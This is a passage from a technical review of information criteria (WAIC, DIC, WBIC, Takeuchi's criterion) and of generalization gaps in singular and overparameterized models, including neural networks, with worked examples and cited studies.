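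The actual error can't be computed as 2λ/n minus the estimate, because the estimate in this formula contains the training loss of the true distribution, which is unknown and varies a lot between samples. In the normal model, this variation completely hides the negative relation, and WAIC, like AIC, is independent of the generalization error.

WAIC and cross-validation estimate the average generalization error over training sets of a given size. A statistician can't use them to tell whether a particular training run did better or worse than that average.

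The negative relation does matter when one compares models on the same data, because the unknown training loss then cancels. In the earlier example of ten normal means, the last five of which are zero, AIC selects the larger model in about 7.5 percent of samples, and WAIC practically agrees with it. These are exactly the samples in which the five unnecessary parameters increase the generalization error by more than 0.005, more than twice the average increase of 0.0025, so selection mistakes happen when they are especially harmful. Watanabe concludes that minimizing either criterion lowers the generalization loss on average but does not ensure the lowest loss on the data at hand.

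For the tanh network, adding the average gap, 2ν/n, to the training error gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.0165, compared with 0.0134 for WAIC. Watanabe's 2022 review calls the inverse relation a disadvantage of both criteria and mentions newer versions that combine leave-one-out with held-out data to reduce the variance.

### The deviance information criterion

Before WAIC, many Bayesian statisticians used the deviance information criterion (DIC), partly because the modelling program BUGS computes it. DIC compares the average log probability under the posterior with the log probability at the posterior mean w̄ of the parameters:

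DIC = Bayes training loss + (2/n) Σ [ log p(xᵢ|w̄) − ⟨log p(xᵢ|w)⟩ ]

In a regular model that contains the truth, the expected value of DIC is correct to order 1/n. But DIC evaluates the model at the posterior mean, and in a singular model the mean of many good parameters can be a bad one. An example is the product model N(ab, 1) with true mean 1 and a prior that is symmetric around zero. The posterior spreads equally over the two branches of the hyperbola ab = 1, so its mean is (0, 0), where the model's mean is 0 instead of 1. The correction in DIC then tends to −1, when it should be about 1/n. As a result, DIC is near 0.42, although even the true distribution has an average loss of 1.42.

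The same thing happened with the tanh network. Relative to the true distribution, DIC averaged −35.1 with a standard deviation of 19.1, while the actual error was 0.0264.

A modified DIC avoids the posterior mean by using the posterior variance of the total log probability of the data. It averaged 0.0415, which is far better but still more than 50% too high. WAIC computes the variance of the log probability for each observation and then adds the variances, while the modified DIC adds the log probabilities first and then computes the variance. In a singular model, the two procedures give different averages even for large n.

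DIC can fail even when the model has no singularity. If the data in the ten-normal-means example have variance 2 but the model assumes variance 1, Watanabe's formula gives both versions of DIC an average of −0.005 relative to the model's best parameter, while the Bayes generalization error is +0.005.

### WBIC and the marginal likelihood

Unlike WAIC, WBIC estimates the marginal likelihood Zₙ, which measures how well the prior and the model together predicted the whole data set. Watanabe points out that the model with the highest marginal likelihood does not in general have the lowest generalization loss.

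Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, starts from the identity

−log Zₙ = ∫₀¹ ⟨n Lₙ(w)⟩_β dβ

where the average is over the posterior at inverse temperature β. Computing the integral would require posteriors at many temperatures. But an integral over an interval of length one equals the integrand at some point inside it, so a single temperature would do if one knew which. Ignoring noise, the average of nK(w) at inverse temperature β is λ/β. Integrating this from about 1/n to 1 gives λ log n, and λ/β takes that value at β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved that the correct inverse temperature is unique and approaches 1/log n, whatever λ is. WBIC is the average of n Lₙ(w) at this temperature.

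This convenience explains why *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) uses WBIC to compare causal graphs. However, WBIC has modest accuracy because it contains a random term of order √(log n), which grows with the sample size, though more slowly than the penalty λ log n. In a discussion of Drton and Plummer's singular BIC, Friel, McKeone and Oates (2016) found that WBIC tends to overestimate the marginal likelihood of normal mixtures, especially in small samples. WBIC can also be sensitive to the prior. Unlike the singular BIC, though, it doesn't need theoretical values or bounds for λ.

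Since WAIC uses the posterior at β = 1 and WBIC the one at β = 1/log n, computing both normally means sampling twice. Hayashi and colleagues derived an equation that links their averages:

n E[WAIC] = E[WBIC] − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n) + o(1)

The last constant is the singular fluctuation at WBIC's temperature. One can estimate both λ and this constant from the draws for WBIC, without the second round of sampling.

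This shortcut is less accurate than ordinary WAIC, as Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge. In the factorization with six hidden units, λ = 17 and log n = 6.2, so the equation subtracts about 89 from WBIC to leave a quantity to which λ contributes only 17. A 10 percent error in the estimate of λ would change the result by 9, about half of the contribution one wants to measure. In general, the shortcut has an error of order √(log n)/n, which exceeds the λ/n term for large n. Hayashi and colleagues leave numerical experiments to future work. For now, the equation is more useful for understanding the two criteria than for computing WAIC.

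### Sampling cost

The most common practical objection to WAIC is that it requires draws from the whole posterior. Even for the tanh network, which has only 18 parameters, Watanabe ran the sampler ten times on each data set from different starting points, with 100,000 steps before collecting any draws, to reduce the effect of local minima.

Vehtari and colleagues reply that a Bayesian statistician has to draw a posterior sample anyway, and that computing WAIC or the leave-one-out loss from it takes very little extra time. This is fair for people who already do Bayesian estimation, but it doesn't help those who have only a single fitted parameter. The argument also depends on the sampler having explored the posterior properly. Watanabe warns that WAIC and the different versions of cross-validation may disagree if it did not. When they use the same draws, agreement between them is weaker evidence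 than it seems.

### A few influential observations

The harmonic mean in leave-one-out cross-validation depends heavily on the few draws under which the observation is very improbable. If the observation strongly influenced the posterior, the weights 1/p(xᵢ|w) can have infinite variance, and one draw can dominate the result. Vehtari and colleagues stabilize the calculation by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest fifth of the weights and replacing those weights with values from the fitted curve. If the fitted shape parameter exceeds 0.7 for an observation, the estimate may be unreliable, and they recommend sampling from the posterior without that observation or using a more robust model. If this happens for many observations, they recommend K-fold cross-validation, which refits the model perhaps ten times, each time leaving out a different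 tenth of the data.

*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* recommends smoothed cross-validation over WAIC, even though the two are asymptotically equal. The asymptotic theory assumes that the variance of log p(xᵢ|w) is small for every observation, and a large variance means that the neglected fourth term may matter. The paper offers only a rule of thumb from simulations, which is that WAIC becomes unreliable if this variance exceeds 0.4 for any single observation.

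Refitting can also fail. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, ran several methods 100 times on up to 37 combinations of models and data sets, many of them deliberately difficult. Smoothed cross-validation was accurate when every shape parameter was at most 0.7. Refitting the model for every left-out part of the data was usually accurate but failed badly in a few cases. For example, when a Poisson model described counts of roaches, refitting underestimated the total log probability of the left-out observations by 17, because 4,000 draws rarely included parameters that made the most extreme counts plausible. With a negative binomial model, which allows more variation, every method was within about 1 of the reference value. It is often more sensible to respond to such a warning by changing the model than by changing the estimator.

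### Dependent and grouped data

Both criteria treat the data as n separate observations, so their results depend on what counts as an observation. Vehtari and colleagues used a study of eight schools, with one estimated effect per school and a model that gives each school its own parameter. When they multiplied the observed effects by up to four, which made the schools differ more, WAIC no longer approximated exact leave-one-out cross-validation.

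A simplified version shows why. Suppose each measurement has variance 1, and the schools' true effects are normal with mean 0 and a known standard deviation of 10. The leave-one-out loss is then 3.73 on average, which is the correct loss for a school that nobody has measured. WAIC is 1.77 on average, very close to the expected loss of 1.76 for a second measurement at one of the same schools. The two criteria differ mostly because they estimate the loss for different prediction problems.

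If the aim is to predict new patients or schools, Vehtari and colleagues advise leaving out all observations of one patient or school together. WAIC and smoothed cross-validation can treat a group as a single observation in theory, but they work less well as the groups grow, because removing a large group changes the posterior too much. For large groups, K-fold cross-validation that leaves out whole groups is safer.

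WAIC has an advantage over leave-one-out cross-validation in regression with fixed inputs. An experimenter may have chosen the inputs, or the inputs may depend on one another, but the outputs are independent given the inputs. Watanabe notes that WAIC still estimates the loss for new outputs at those inputs, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation does not.

### When a held-out set is better

A held-out set measures the loss of the trained model itself. When that model is bad, the held-out estimate is high, whereas the error estimates from WAIC and cross-validation are low. In the comparison of ten normal means with five, the difference in log loss on one new observation has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A held-out set of 10,000 observations therefore measures the average difference to within about 0.0007, precisely enough to detect the typical increase in loss of 0.0025 from using the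 larger model and to recognize the samples in which that model did much worse.

The excess over the unknown true distribution is much harder to measure. A single fitted model's loss on new data has a standard deviation of about 2.2 across observations, a thousand times the variation in generalization error between training sets of 1,000 observations. It would take about a million held-out observations to reduce the uncertainty to the size of that variation.

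Holding data out also makes the model worse. In the factorization with six hidden units, setting aside 100 of the 500 observations raises the expected error from 0.034 to 0.0425. With a few hundred observations and a reliable posterior sample, WAIC or cross-validation is therefore usually the better choice. With plentiful data, the increase in error is negligible, and a held-out set works for any measure of performance. One can also choose it to resemble the intended use, for instance by drawing it from new patients. It requires only predictions, not a posterior, so it works even for a network trained by gradient descent, which has a single set of weights.

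## When the truth is only near a singular point, or outside the model

Most of the exact results so far are for a truth that lies exactly at a singular point, as when the true function is zero or the true matrix has rank 3. One objection is that real data never come from such a source, so singular learning theory describes only coincidences. For example, the singular points of the tanh unit a·tanh(bx) form a cross in the (a, b) plane. The cross has no area, so if the true a and b came from any distribution with a density, they would lie on it with probability zero. Everywhere else the Fisher matrix is invertible, λ is 1, and the classical gap of 2/n is correct for large n.

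### How many observations the classical count needs

The signal is the root mean square of a·tanh(bx) over the inputs. For standard normal inputs and small b, it is about |ab|, and its estimate has a standard error of about 1/√n. The classical count therefore cannot apply until √n·|ab| is large. A signal of 0.05 equals one standard error at n = 400. With far fewer observations, the training and generalization errors are close to what they would be if the true function were zero.

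Once the signal is detectable, a and b still count as two parameters only when the data determine them separately, which requires enough data to see the curvature of the tanh. If b = 1 and the signal is 0.05, the inverse Fisher matrix gives b a standard error of about 81/√n, which falls to the size of b at n ≈ 6,600. If b = 0.1 instead, the tanh is almost straight over the range of the inputs, and the standard error doesn't fall to the size of b until n ≈ 1.5 million. Until the data can separate a from b, the unit behaves roughly like a model with one parameter, its slope ab.

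The same happens in larger models. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, fitted an 8 × 8 matrix factorization with six hidden units to 200 observations from a true matrix of rank 2. Here λ = 24, while half the parameter count is 30 after removing the symmetry. The average Bayesian error over 200 data sets was 0.117, close to 24/200 = 0.12, and AIC's average estimate was 0.150. If the true matrix had four more singular values of 0.02 each, its rank would be 6, the truth would be regular, and λ would be 30. But ignoring all four values would produce a divergence of only 0.0008, so at n = 200 the error would barely change. The error would return to the classical value of 30/n only after tens of thousands of observations.

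### Truths a few standard errors away

Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, studied this intermediate regime by letting the truth approach the singularity as n grows. Their model predicts

y = a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) + noise

where the functions e_j are uncorrelated with mean square one. The true coefficients have length s/√n, so the truth is always s standard errors from the zero function, and its divergence from that function is s²/(2n).

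Using the products w_j = ab_j as parameters turns the model into ordinary linear regression with N coefficients, whose error is N/(2n) wherever the truth lies. The singularity therefore matters only through the prior. A smooth prior on a and b that treats all directions of b alike gives w a density proportional to ‖w‖^(−(N−1)) near zero.

When s = 0, the Bayesian generalization error is 1/(2n) for every N, and when s is very large it is N/(2n). In between, it can exceed both. Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, a shorter conference paper, report that the error is above N/(2n) when N = 2 and s > 2.8, and when N = 3 and s is between 3.8 and 6.8. For a fixed signal of 0.05, these ranges correspond to more than about 3,100 observations and to roughly 5,800 to 18,500. For N of 4 or more, they found the error to be below the regular value at every distance.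 The evidence for this is numerical for N up to 6, together with an expansion for large s:

generalization error ≈ [N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/s²] / (2n)

training error ≈ [−N + (N − 1)²/s²] / (2n)

The threshold at N = 3 comes from a trade-off between bias and variance. The prior pulls the estimate toward zero by about (N − 1)/s standard errors. This adds a squared bias of (N − 1)²/s² but reduces the estimate's variance by 2(N − 1)(N − 2)/s². The table gives the coefficients of 1/s².

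| N | Added squared bias | Saved variance | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| 10 | 81 | 144 | −63 |

In small models, the error is only slightly above the regular value, by about 2 percent when N = 2 and s = 5.

Near the singularity, the training error no longer mirrors the generalization error, and Watanabe and Amari concluded that conventional methods cannot estimate one from the other. The gap in their expansion is [N − (N − 1)(N − 2)/s²]/n, which depends on the unknown s. In this model the average functional variance equals the bracketed quantity, so WAIC's correction is right on average even though s is unknown.

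Choosing a model by marginal likelihood works less well here. For any fixed s, this method selects the zero function with probability approaching one as n grows, because the penalty on the larger model grows like ½ log n while the evidence for the signal stays bounded. With N = 10 and s = 5, the zero function's error is 12.5/n, while the larger model's is below 5/n.

### A wrong model with one best parameter

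A second version of the objection is that the truth lies outside the model. A network that is too small for its task probably needs all its units, so its best parameter should be isolated.

If the expected loss also curves upward in every direction around that parameter, the equations of state hold and the gap is tr(IJ⁻¹)/n, as Watanabe proved in 2009. The functional variance multiplied by β and the sample estimate of Takeuchi's trace both fluctuate around the true trace by order 1/√n, but they differ from each other only by order 1/n, so for large n they nearly agree even in a single data set.

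The objection is right that λ = d/2 here, but the gap need not be d/n. The 2009 paper went further and stated that the equations apply without any condition on the truth. A year later, Watanabe found that they need an extra condition in the remaining case, where the model is wrong and its best parameters are singular.

### Relatively finite variance

Let w₀ be a best parameter and let f(x, w) = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w) be the log density ratio. Its mean under the true distribution is the excess loss of w over w₀. The ratio has relatively finite variance if some constant c satisfies

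E[f(x, w)²] ≤ c · E[f(x, w)] for every w

The sum of f over the n observations determines how the likelihood of w compares with that of w₀. The mean of this sum is n times the excess loss, and under the condition its variance is at most c times its mean. When the mean is well above c, noise rarely reverses the comparison, so the posterior concentrates on parameters with an excess loss of order 1/n. Without the condition, noise can reverse the comparison even for parameters with a much larger excess loss. The proof of the standard form also needs the condition to divide f by the square root of the excess loss.

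The condition holds if the model contains the truth or if the truth is regular for the model. It can also hold when neither is true, for example when the model is N(ab, 1) and the data have mean 0 and variance 2. The excess loss is then ½a²b² and the mean of f² is 2a²b² + ¼a⁴b⁴, so the condition holds on any bounded parameter set. In general, though, Watanabe warns that it fails for singular truths outside the model. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) still lists it as an assumption.

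Watanabe gives an example of failure. The data are two-dimensional and normal, with mean (0, 0) and identity covariance. The model has the same covariance but requires the mean to be

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1))

The squared distance of this point from the origin is 1 + a⁴, so near a = 0 the model nearly follows a circle centred on the truth. Moving along the model changes the distribution at unit speed at a = 0, so the Fisher information is 1, but the loss rises by only ½a⁴. At that point J = 0 and I = 1, so Takeuchi's trace is infinite.

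The noise in the log likelihood is about √n·a, and the penalty is ½na⁴. They balance at a distance of order n^(−1/6), where the excess loss is of order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n. To leading order, the MLE's average error relative to the best parameter is 0.165·n^(−2/3) on new data and −0.495·n^(−2/3) on the training data. For a million observations, the gap between these two errors is 66/n, although the model has only one parameter.

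In this example, Bayes prediction does better than the best single parameter by 0.165·n^(−2/3), because it averages distributions along an arc and the average lies inside the arc, closer to the truth. The functional variance grows like n^(1/3), so the singular fluctuation ν is infinite. The law λ/n fails, but the equations of state still hold at the slower rate, so WAIC remains correct on average to leading order.

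### Two equally good distributions

The condition also fails if two different distributions in the model are equally close to the truth, because f then has mean zero and positive variance. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) studies a single sigmoid unit fitted to a trapezoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0. The unit can fit either the rise or the fall, and the two fits are mirror images with the same expected loss.

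The fit that better suits the sample has a training loss that is, on average, μ/√n below its generalization loss. The constant μ is σ/√(2π), where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two fits' log probabilities for an observation. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, as in their experiment, μ is about 1.8. At n = 600 the MLE's gap is therefore about 0.07, about twenty times the classical 2/n.

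Nagayasu and Watanabe prove that the marginal likelihood contains a corresponding term of order √n, and their simulations with 100 to 600 observations agree. From this term they derive a Bayesian generalization loss that is μ/(2√n) below the loss of either optimum. The reduction comes from rare samples, a fraction of order 1/√n, in which both optima fit almost equally well and the posterior mixes them. Nagayasu and Watanabe instead attribute it to the posterior selecting the optimum nearest to the data. Selection explains the lower training loss but not the lower generalization loss, because both optima are equally good on new data.

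They leave open whether WAIC remains valid. It may not, because in most samples the posterior lies almost entirely at one of the two optima, and the functional variance then does not reflect the choice between them.

An exact tie requires a symmetry and so may never occur, but as before, a near tie has the same effect when the sample is small enough. If the two losses differ by 0.01, the difference reaches one standard error only at about 200,000 observations, and well below that the model behaves as if they were tied.

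### Fixed models and growing models

The objection is mostly right for a fixed model and unlimited data. The classical results then hold unless the truth has an exact symmetry or needs fewer components than the model has. If the model does not contain the truth, Takeuchi's trace replaces d in these results.

Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, remarks that for a deep network even a huge sample is far from infinite. If the parameter space is divided into regions, and region k has lowest loss L_k and learning coefficient λ_k, the posterior concentrates where nL_k + λ_k log n is smallest. It can therefore stay in a simpler, less accurate region and then jump to a more accurate one as n grows. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* describes the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Suppose one region has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 5, and another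 has no excess loss and λ = 15. The posterior concentrates in the first until n is about 9,100, although the second predicts better from n = 1,000 on.

Finite samples also limit the singular theory. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that even in a clean singular model, the limiting value of λ applies only once the amount of data is roughly exponential in model size. At realistic sample sizes, its measurements show more degeneracy than the singularity alone predicts, and so better generalization. If this holds widely, a network's exact λ is an idealization, just as d/2 is.

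The objection is weakest when people enlarge their models as data accumulate, as they usually do. Suppose the true function is a sum of components whose sizes are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. With 400 observations, the twentieth component is one standard error in size, and about 30 components lie between half a standard error and two. With 40,000 observations, the first 20 are easy to estimate, but about 300 others now lie in that range. A model large enough to include them always has many barely detectable components, and their number grows with n. Neither d/2 nor the λ for a truth that lies exactly in a smaller model then gives the right error. Watanabe and Amari's analysis describes one such component in a model of fixed size and does not extend to a growing number of them.

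## When a network has more parameters than data

Many networks have more parameters d than training observations n. This breaks the classical relation too, but for a different reason from singularity.

Singularity depends on the model and the true distribution, not on the sample size. The product model N(ab, 1) with true mean zero has only two parameters, but it is singular at any sample size. Overparameterization depends on how the number of parameters d compares with the sample size n, and a regular model can be overparameterized. For example, linear regression with independent standard normal inputs is regular even with a million coefficients and a thousand observations, because the Fisher matrix is proportional to the identity for any number of inputs and different coefficients always give different distributions.

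Having more parameters than data is easy to confuse with singularity because both involve a matrix without an inverse. The Fisher matrix averages over all possible inputs, while its sample version averages over only the n observed inputs and so has rank at most n. If the number of coefficients d is greater than n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, but only one gives the true distribution. Enough additional data would identify that vector, whereas in a singular model no amount of data would identify a unique one.

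### Regression with many inputs

Suppose the noise in this regression has variance 1. The mean squared error is then twice the log loss, apart from a constant, so the classical gap in squared error is 2d/n. With 1,000 observations and 500 coefficients, least squares has an expected squared error of 0.50 on the training data and 2.00 on new data. The gap is 1.50, while the classical formula gives 1.00.

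Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, separate two sources of this gap. For new outputs at the same 1,000 inputs, the expected error is 1.50, and the gap is exactly 2d/n for any d up to n. The other 0.50 appears because new observations also have new inputs. For normal inputs, the whole gap is

(d/n) · [2 + (d + 1)/(n − d − 1)]

The extra term comes from directions in which the training inputs happen to vary little. With 500 inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample matrix is about 0.09, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. The data determine the coefficients poorly along such a direction, which adds little prediction error at the training inputs but more at new ones.

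As long as d is well below n, one can therefore still predict the gap from d and n by using a different formula. Above n, least squares fits the training data exactly, and the usual choice among the exact fits is the one with the shortest coefficient vector. Gradient descent started at zero also ends there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the limiting error when d and n are both large and have the ratio γ = d/n. With the noise variance included, the expected squared error on new data is

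1 + γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

1 + r²(1 − 1/γ) + 1/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

where r² is the squared length of the true coefficient vector. The table uses n = 1,000 and r² = 5.

| Parameters | Error on training data | Error on new data | Gap | Classical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 2.2 |
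| 2,000 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 20.0 |

In the last three rows, the training error is always zero while the error on new data ranges from 4.5 to 11.5, so the first does not indicate the second. The gap now also depends on r², which is unknown, so no formula in d and n alone can be right. Naganuma and colleagues cite a related 2024 theorem by Gastpar and colleagues, which states that in the overparameterized setting, no bound computed only from the training data can be tight for every learning algorithm and every distribution.

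The error on new data rises until d is close to n and then falls again, as part of a pattern called double descent. The first descent is missing here because even the smallest model contains the true model, whereas in practice a very small model leaves out much of the signal. The peak occurs because the smallest eigenvalue of the sample matrix approaches zero as d approaches n, and least squares divides the noise by it. With many more parameters than data, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue moves away from zero again.

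*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) shows that the error diverges at d = n and that a well-chosen penalty on the squared length of the coefficients lowers it at every ratio d/n. For d = n and r² = 5, the best penalty reduces the error on new data from infinity to about 2.8. The penalized estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior, so Bayesian prediction with a suitable prior has no such peak.

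### Takeuchi's criterion in small networks

A deep network can be both singular and overparameterized. Researchers have nevertheless tested Takeuchi's criterion on such networks. The criterion replaces the parameter count with the trace of IJ⁻¹, where I measures the noise in the gradient and J measures the curvature of the loss.

In their experiment with 2,000 images of house numbers, Thomas and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 8 to 100 units. With 49 inputs and 10 outputs, the network has roughly 500 to 6,000 parameters, and it has more parameters than images above about 33 hidden units. To invert J, they discarded every eigenvalue below a thousandth of the largest. Lower thresholds sometimes made the estimate very noisy, and higher ones made it much too small.

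They also kept the network at 70 hidden units and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The parameter count did not change, so AIC's correction stayed the same however many labels were random. Takeuchi's criterion followed the measured gap more closely. In a larger comparison across five architectures, three image data sets and 5,000 to 50,000 images, it was also a much better guide to the gap than curvature alone.

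### Networks near the neural tangent kernel regime

Gradient descent changes a network's output f(x, w) at an input x by an amount that depends on the products

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, w) · ∇f(x′, w)

where x′ is a training input and the gradients are with respect to the parameters. K is called the neural tangent kernel. In a wide enough network with suitable random starting parameters s, K hardly changes during training, and

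f(x, w) ≈ f(x, s) + ∇f(x, s) · (w − s)

A network for which this holds is in the neural tangent kernel regime. It behaves like a linear regression whose d inputs are the components of the gradient ∇f(x, s), so it has the overparameterization problem with almost no other complications.

Naganuma and colleagues treated a high d/n as a rough sign of this regime. They could not compute the matrices exactly for most of their networks. For ResNet-8, a small convolutional network, this would have required nearly 200 terabytes of memory. One of their substitutes was the trace of the gradient noise matrix divided by the trace of the Fisher matrix. The table gives this ratio's rank correlation with the measured gap among networks trained with different settings, such as learning rates. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small photographs.

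| Network and data | d/n | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, reduced MNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| 3 layers, reduced MNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| 3 linear layers with skip connections, reduced MNIST | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| 6 layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

A more controlled comparison shows the same pattern. For a three-layer network with skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it), the correlation was −0.19 at d/n = 0.02. Widening the network until d/n was 13.9 raised the correlation to 0.83 on the same data.

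The approximation explains only some of the failures. Using the full matrices changed the correlation from −0.46 to 0.53 for the two-layer network but left it at −0.62 for the three-layer network.

The theoretical justification is weaker than the correlations. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the Fisher matrix is invertible in this regime because it has the same eigenvalues as the kernel matrix. But the two matrices share only their nonzero eigenvalues. The kernel matrix has one row for each training example and output, while the Fisher matrix computed from those examples has d rows. If d is larger, the additional eigenvalues are all zero, so the Fisher matrix is not invertible. Infinitely many exact fits also minimize the training loss, and gradient descent reaches the one nearest to its starting point.

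A benchmark from the same year, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It covered many measures, including AIC, Takeuchi's criterion and WAIC, for three kinds of convolutional network. It compared networks that differed in only one setting at a time, so that large differences between architectures could not dominate the result. Naganuma took part in both studies. According to Naganuma and colleagues, information criteria often had negligible predictive power on ordinary test images in the benchmark, though they predicted the gap on corrupted images better. Nakai and colleagues advise against relying on any single measure in all conditions.

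### Why the criterion can work

The trace of IJ⁻¹ can stay moderate even when the curvature matrix J is nearly singular, because the gradient noise is usually small in the directions where the curvature is small. Thomas and colleagues found that, after some training, the noise matrix I was almost proportional to J. If I = αJ on the k directions left after discarding small eigenvalues, the trace is kα, however small the remaining eigenvalues are.

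The result then depends on k, and therefore on the threshold. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, reports that classification networks with C classes typically have about C² eigenvalues that stand out from a main group of smaller ones. Papyan computes the average gradient of each class's examples under every possible label, right or wrong, and traces most of these large eigenvalues to differences between the averages for the same class. A network with ten classes would have about 100 large eigenvalues, whether it has thousands of parameters or millions. A threshold between the two groups would therefore give an effective number of parameters that hardly depends on d.

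Discarding small eigenvalues also makes sense because training takes a limited number of steps. If the curvature stays constant, t steps of size η cover a fraction 1 − exp(−ηht) of the distance to the optimum along a direction with curvature h. Thomas and colleagues used a step size of 0.005 and 150,000 steps in the house-number experiment. A direction with curvature 0.001 would then be about 53 percent fitted, and one with curvature 0.0001 only about 7 percent. Training therefore fits little noise along the flattest directions, so they should add little to the gap.

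A less favorable explanation is that both studies computed the criterion on data the network had not seen. Consider a two-class classifier that assigns 99 percent probability to each of its answers but is right in only 90 percent of new cases. The gradient noise depends on the classifier's actual errors, while the Fisher matrix depends on the errors implied by its predicted probabilities. If the output gradients have similar lengths for all inputs, the ratio of the gradient noise trace to the Fisher trace is about 9.9 on new data. On training data that the network always classifies correctly, the ratio is about 0.01.

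This network has a log loss of about 0.47 on new data and 0.01 on the training data. Its overconfidence makes both the gap and the ratio computed from new data large. The ratio computed from training data would indicate almost no gap. Part of the correlation therefore comes from measuring performance on held-out data, and anyone who has such data can measure the gap directly.

The trace ratio also can't give the size of the gap. If the noise matrix is α times the Fisher matrix, the ratio is α, while the full trace is α times the number of directions. The two could differ enormously for VGG-16, which has about 134 million parameters. A high rank correlation shows only that the ratio puts networks in nearly the right order.

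This is consistent with singular learning theory. If J is the Fisher matrix, inverted only on its nonzero eigenvalues, and the model contains the truth, then the trace approximately counts the independent directions in which the distribution can change at the fitted parameter. In N(ab, 1) the count is 1, which gives the correct maximum likelihood gap of 1/n. In the linear network with 50 inputs, one hidden unit and 50 outputs, the count is 99, which would give a gap of 99/n, but the actual gap when the true matrix is zero is about 190/n. The modified criterion can correct for surplus parameters, but not for a true distribution at the tip of a cone, which is where the zero matrix lies. Near the neural tangent kernel regime, the model is almost linear in its parameters, so its set of distributions has no such tip on which to test the criterion.

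The failures outside this regime also don't clearly support singular theory. These networks had at least ten observations per parameter, so too little data can't be the cause. Singularity might be the cause, but the three-layer networks received only 300 updates, and Takeuchi's derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. The linear network with skip connections also has redundant parameters, yet its correlation was 0.93.

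### Functional variance from noisy gradient descent

WAIC is based on the functional variance V, which needs no threshold for small eigenvalues. A direction in parameter space that has no effect on the predictions for the training data adds nothing to V, however widely the posterior spreads along it.

Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, prove that V can also work when d is at least n. They study linear regression with noise variance σ² and a normal prior whose variance is σ²/(αn) for each coefficient. Let h₁, h₂, … be the eigenvalues of the sample matrix. The Gibbs gap, which is the average gap for a single parameter drawn from the posterior, satisfies

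n × gap = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α)

Each direction counts as a fraction of a parameter, close to 1 if the data determine it well and close to 0 if they do not. For large n, the expected value of V differs from the sum of these fractions by an amount of order 1/√n, regardless of d.

The theorem assumes that the total variance of the inputs stays bounded as d grows, which also keeps the effective number of parameters bounded, even if the actual number is far larger. The theorem therefore does not apply to the regression with 500 independent inputs, where the total variance is d. It also concerns new outputs at the training inputs, so it leaves out the part of the gap that comes from new inputs. Because the posterior in this model is exactly normal, the result extends V to overparameterized models but not to singular ones.

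In a test with 800 observations, 1,200 coefficients and α = 0.1, the eigenvalues fell like 1/i². The true value of n × gap was 4.46, and V averaged 4.37. Takeuchi's criterion, with J inverted on all its nonzero eigenvalues, gave 788. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the criterion, because 788 is close to the n × gap of 800 that an unpenalized fit would have at the same inputs. With the threshold of Thomas and colleagues, the criterion would have kept 31 directions and given about 31, still about seven times the true value. Okuno and Yano note that adding the penalty's curvature to J before inverting it makes the criterion behave much like V.

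A neural network has no simple formula for its posterior, so Okuno and Yano approximate it with Langevin sampling:

1. Start from the trained parameters.
2. Repeatedly take a small gradient step on the penalized training loss and add normal noise to every parameter.
3. Treat the resulting parameters as posterior draws and compute V from them, as for WAIC.

This requires only first derivatives. In the same regression test, it gave 4.34.

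They then applied the method to tanh networks with one hidden layer of 50 to 150 units and 5 to 15 inputs, which have between 350 and 2,550 parameters. With 1,000 observations, the largest network had an n × gap of 31.9, and the Langevin estimate was 32.8. At this sample size, the estimates for all networks with more than 1,000 parameters were within about 20 percent of the measured values. With 50 observations, they were far too low. For the largest network, the estimate was 7.3 and the measured value was 15.9.

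Short sampling runs are a plausible cause. Over the 3,000 steps, the added noise alone would move each parameter by about 0.17, but the prior for 50 observations has a standard deviation of 4.5. With fewer data, the gradient steps are also smaller, so the sampler takes longer to cover the posterior. The estimate therefore describes the neighbourhood of the trained parameters better than the whole posterior.

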